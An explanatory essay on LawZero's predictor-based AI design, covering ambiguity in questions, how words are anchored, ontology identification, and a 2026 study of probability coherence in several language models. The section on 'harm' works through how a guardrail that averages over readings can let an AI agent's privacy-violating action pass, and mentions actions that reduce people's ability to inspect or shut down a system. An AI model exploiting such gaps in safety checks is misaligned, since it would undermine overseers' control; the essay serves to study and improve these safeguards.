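Bengio and colleagues don't expect every question to come with resolution rules. They require the Predictor to have semantic coverage, which means it must not confidently exclude the reading the asker intended unless the data logically justify doing so. Any remaining ambiguity should appear as uncertainty in the answer.

Suppose that before the summit, someone asks whether Zelenskyy will wear a suit there. On a loose reading, any matching jacket and trousers would count, and the probability is 0.9. On a strict reading, only a traditional business suit with a tie would count, and the probability is 0.2. If the Predictor gives the loose reading a weight of 0.7 and the strict one 0.3, its answer is

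0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69

(All these numbers are invented.) This answer has semantic coverage because it excludes neither reading, but it is too low for someone who meant the loose reading and more than three times too high for someone who meant the strict one.

It also hides the most useful part of the forecast. Every outfit that passes the strict test passes the loose one too, so there are three possible outcomes:

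| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| A suit on both readings | 0.2 |
| A suit on the loose reading only | 0.7 |
| Not a suit on either reading | 0.1 |

The most likely outcome is that people will disagree about the answer, which nobody could guess from 0.69 alone.

The average is the right number for a bettor who thinks there is a 70% chance the voters will use the loose reading. But most askers know which reading they meant, or can decide once they see the alternatives, so it is more helpful to give them both readings with a probability for each. Ordinary calibration tests would not reveal the problem with giving only the average. If 70% of people who ask such questions mean the loose reading, about 69% of the answers will turn out to be yes, which matches the average.

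LawZero's design could return the readings separately. The Explainer could propose "the asker would count any matching jacket and trousers" as an intermediate statement, and the Predictor would supply the weights and the two probabilities. Bengio and colleagues say the system can show the Explainer's statements alongside its answer, but they don't require it to list readings. Any reading the Explainer never proposed would also be missing from the list.

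### How words get their meaning in the design

Coverage deals with questions that have several reasonable readings. The Predictor must also avoid attaching a meaning to "rain" that no speaker has in mind. To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues rely on semantic anchoring, the idea that a statement's links to other statements and observations fix its meaning.

The variable for "it rained in Montreal on Tuesday" has to fit many records. It should get the same probability as "il a plu à Montréal mardi". It follows from "it poured in Montreal on Tuesday" and conflicts with "Montreal stayed dry all day". It helps explain gauge readings, cancelled baseball games and complaints about wet shoes. A network that gave the words another meaning would predict many of these records badly, or would need a longer description to account for them.

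A meaning that differs from the usual one only in the future would fit every existing record. Suppose "rain" meant rain until the end of 2029 and snow after that, an example of the kind the philosopher Nelson Goodman devised in the 1950s. No gauge reading or paraphrase from before 2030 counts against this meaning, so only the preference for shorter descriptions excludes it. That preference is probably enough here, because describing the odd meaning requires a date that has no other use.

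Anchoring is weaker where people use a word inconsistently. Thousands of records distinguish a downpour from a dry day, but they don't settle whether a barely visible drizzle counts as rain, because some people call it rain and others don't. More text would only improve the network's estimate of how many people call it rain. Bengio and colleagues say that when anchoring is weak, the system should become uncertain or decline to answer. They also accept that fluency with words doesn't guarantee that a factual statement has the intended meaning.

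### "Harm", and questions that may have no right reading

"Harmful" is the most important word in the safety argument and one of the hardest to define. LawZero's guardrail blocks outputs that would raise the chance of a harmful event too much, and people must specify that event. Bengio and colleagues call this a "very difficult normative question" that they do not resolve. They say the definition doesn't need to be perfect, since the Predictor is not trained to satisfy it. Their examples include actions that "meaningfully reduce" people's ability to inspect or shut down the system, and "severe" harm to users' mental health, but "meaningfully" and "severe" are as open to interpretation as "suit" was.

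They expect ambiguity to make the guardrail more careful, because a dangerous reading adds to the estimated risk. How much it adds depends on its weight. Suppose a simple guardrail blocks any action with more than a 5% chance of harm, and an AI agent wants to publish a company's salary list. If "harm" means physical injury, the chance is 0.1%. If it includes loss of privacy, the chance is 90%. With weights of 0.96 and 0.04, the average is

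0.96 × 0.001 + 0.04 × 0.9 ≈ 0.037

The guardrail would allow the action. Blocking every action that is harmful under any reading would prevent this, but it would also block nearly everything, since even turning down a job applicant harms someone in some sense. The designers have to decide which readings count, and they can't derive that decision from the Predictor's uncertainty. A mistaken choice would bias every check in the same direction.

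The weights in these examples assume that one reading is correct and the Predictor doesn't know which. For some vague words, there may be no correct reading, though philosophers disagree about this. Timothy Williamson holds that words such as "suit" have exact boundaries that nobody can know, so 0.69 could be an ordinary probability. On a rival view, supervaluationism, a statement is true only if it is true on every acceptable way of making it precise. "He will wear a suit" would then have a 0.2 chance of being true, a 0.1 chance of being false and a 0.7 chance of being neither. LawZero's variables can only be true or false, so the design can't represent the third possibility. Listing the readings avoids the dispute, because each one is precise enough to be true or false.

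The same approach works for some moral questions. LawZero says the Predictor can estimate whether an action is likely to violate a particular moral principle. "Does this break the hospital's rule on consent?" and "would most Canadians object to this?" both have answers that someone could check. But a person who asks whether the action is *wrong* may mean neither of these, and may not accept any checkable question as a substitute. If moral claims don't describe anything, as some philosophers think, a probability of 0.6 that the action is wrong has no clear meaning. Even if they do, no measurement would show whether the Predictor had learned the right concept.

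### When the asker's categories don't match the world's

In the cases so far, askers could choose a reading once they saw the options, but sometimes they lack the concepts to choose. They then face what AI safety researchers call the ontology identification problem, which is to find what a human term corresponds to in a model that divides the world up differently.

In Newton's physics, a body's momentum is its mass times its velocity, and its mass stays the same however fast it moves. No quantity in Einstein's theory has both properties. Rest mass is the same at every speed. "Relativistic mass" gives the right momentum when multiplied by velocity, but it increases with speed and is 25% larger than rest mass at 60% of the speed of light. The philosopher Hartry Field argued in 1973 that Newton's word "mass" referred partly to rest mass and partly to relativistic mass.

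Suppose someone in 1850 could have asked a model that had learned relativity whether fast-moving bodies gain mass. The answer is no for rest mass and yes for relativistic mass. Asking which one the person meant would not have helped, because nobody had yet drawn the distinction. A useful reply would first have had to explain some physics. A probability of 0.5 would have satisfied semantic coverage, but it would have suggested uncertainty about the physics when only the meaning of "mass" was unclear.

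The Predictor uses human language for its observed and hidden variables, so in principle it needs no separate dictionary. But its network may compute with categories that have no names. Bengio and colleagues say overlapping theories, such as physics and chemistry, can coexist in one causal model. They expect to need a better formal account of how descriptions at different levels relate, and leave that for later work. Until someone provides it, the design depends on anchoring to connect human terms to what the network has learned, and anchoring is weakest for things nobody has described.

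### Whether words learned from text refer to anything

Some philosophers raise a more basic doubt about whether a system that learns from text can use "rain" to refer to rain at all. In 2020, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this doubt by imagining an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands. It learns to predict the islanders' messages so well that it can impersonate one of them. When the other asks for help using some sticks to fight off a bear, the octopus has no useful reply, because it has never connected the words to bears or sticks.

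Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, sets out three arguments for the view that chatbots' words are literally meaningless:

- Words refer through a chain of causes that leads back to things in the world, and a chatbot is not part of that chain in the right way.
- Words have meaning because a speaker intends to communicate something, and chatbots have no such intentions.
- Speakers give words meaning by following conventions, which requires that they could have done otherwise, and chatbots can't.

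Mallory notes that supporters of the first argument seldom explain why training on a huge body of human text would not connect a chatbot to the right causes. Mallory still accepts that current chatbots' outputs are meaningless, but argues that people can learn from them through a kind of make-believe. For example, if someone says the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, you can find it on a map without believing Italy is a boot.

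The second and third arguments are less of a threat to the Predictor than to a chatbot, because the person asking supplies the sentence and intends something by it, and the Predictor only returns a number. A thermometer has no intentions either, yet people learn the temperature from it. The argument from causes still matters, because a thermometer is useful only if heat moves the mercury. LawZero's records include gauge readings, which rain causes, so the Predictor's answers about rain could depend on rain through the data. Mallory separates what a network represents internally from whether its text has meaning, and only the first matters for the Predictor. The Predictor's numbers could therefore be useful even if the philosophical dispute remains unsettled.

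### Testing whether probabilities agree

Researchers can't look up what a model means by a sentence, but they can check whether its answers fit together. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven language models on the law of total probability, which LawZero's system relies on whenever it averages over intermediate statements:

*P*(*X*) = Σ *P*(*z*) *P*(*X* | *z*)

In one item, three sources had reported on whether an invented textile plant would close, and the model saw the sources' track records. Separate prompts asked for the probability that the plant would close, the probability that one of the sources, a newspaper, was careful, and the probability of closure if the newspaper was careful or careless. The correct answers satisfy the law:

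0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Potash measured the gap, in log-odds, between each model's direct answer and the answer implied by its other probabilities. A gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points for answers near 50%. It posed some items in three wordings, such as "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that", to separate gaps that depended on the wording from those that persisted across wordings.

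| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The persistent figure gives extra weight to large gaps. DeepSeek was almost exactly consistent on most items but far off on a few, so its persistent figure is higher than its average. The estimates are rough, and those for Opus, Grok and GLM are compatible with no persistent gap.

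GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus were consistent to within two percentage points on average, without the kind of training LawZero proposes. Longer reasoning didn't seem to help, since these two models used the fewest reasoning tokens. For models with persistent gaps, averaging repeated answers would not remove the inconsistency. Replacing the direct answer with the one implied by the other probabilities would not reliably help either, because for every model the implied answer was closer to the truth less than half the time.

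The gaps are still a useful warning sign. Depending on the model, answers with a gap above 0.5 had errors 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as those of answers with a gap of 0.1 or less. Researchers can compute the gap without knowing the truth, so they could use it on questions that nobody can yet answer.

In one of the failures, DeepSeek misread the question. A table showed how well 300 batteries had kept their capacity after fast or slow charging. Technicians had chosen the charging speed, and had mostly used slow charging for the older production line, whose batteries lasted longer. The question was how likely a randomly chosen battery would be to keep its capacity if someone charged it slowly, whichever line it came from. The correct answer was 0.605, but DeepSeek answered 0.6735, which is exactly the share that kept their capacity among the batteries technicians had chosen to charge slowly.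 Its answers to the component questions were all correct and implied 0.605, so the consistency check exposed the mistake.

### Consistent answers to the wrong question

The check caught DeepSeek because the model misread only one of the questions. If a model misreads a word in the same way everywhere, its answers will still agree. Let *f* replace each statement with the one the model has mistaken it for, and suppose that the replacement respects "not" and "and". The model's answer to *y* is then *P*(*f*(*y*)), where *P* obeys the laws of probability. Applying the law of total probability to the replaced statements gives

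*P*(*f*(*X*)) = Σ *P*(*f*(*z*)) *P*(*f*(*X*) | *f*(*z*))

These are exactly the model's own answers, so it passes the test. A model that treated "rain" as including snow might give Montreal a 50% chance of rain on New Year's Day without ever contradicting itself. The permutation argument about reference works in a similar way, and so does a Predictor that consistently answers what a well-informed person would conclude.

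Potash's results include a mild version of this problem. Some items gave every probability as a number, and others used words such as "usually". The models' direct answers were off by an average of 0.09 on the numerical items and 0.69 on the verbal ones. Part of the error on the verbal items comes from how the models turned "usually" into a number, since the right answers were based on hidden figures. A model that takes "usually" to mean 60% when the writer meant 80% can be consistent and still give the wrong answer.

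Passing such tests is necessary, because a model whose answers conflict must give the wrong probability for at least one question. The wider tests that Bengio and colleagues suggest, with paraphrases, translations and contradictions, would catch more misreadings. A model that confused rain with snow would misjudge "it rained, so it was probably above freezing", unless it had also misread "freezing". Each further word the model would have to misread makes the mistake less likely, and a thermometer reading would expose the mistake.

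No instrument fixes the meaning of "harm" or "wrong". Researchers could instead write a few hundred short cases, ask the people who will rely on the system which ones each word applies to, and compare their judgements with the Predictor's. Where those people disagree with each other, the designers would still have to choose a definition.
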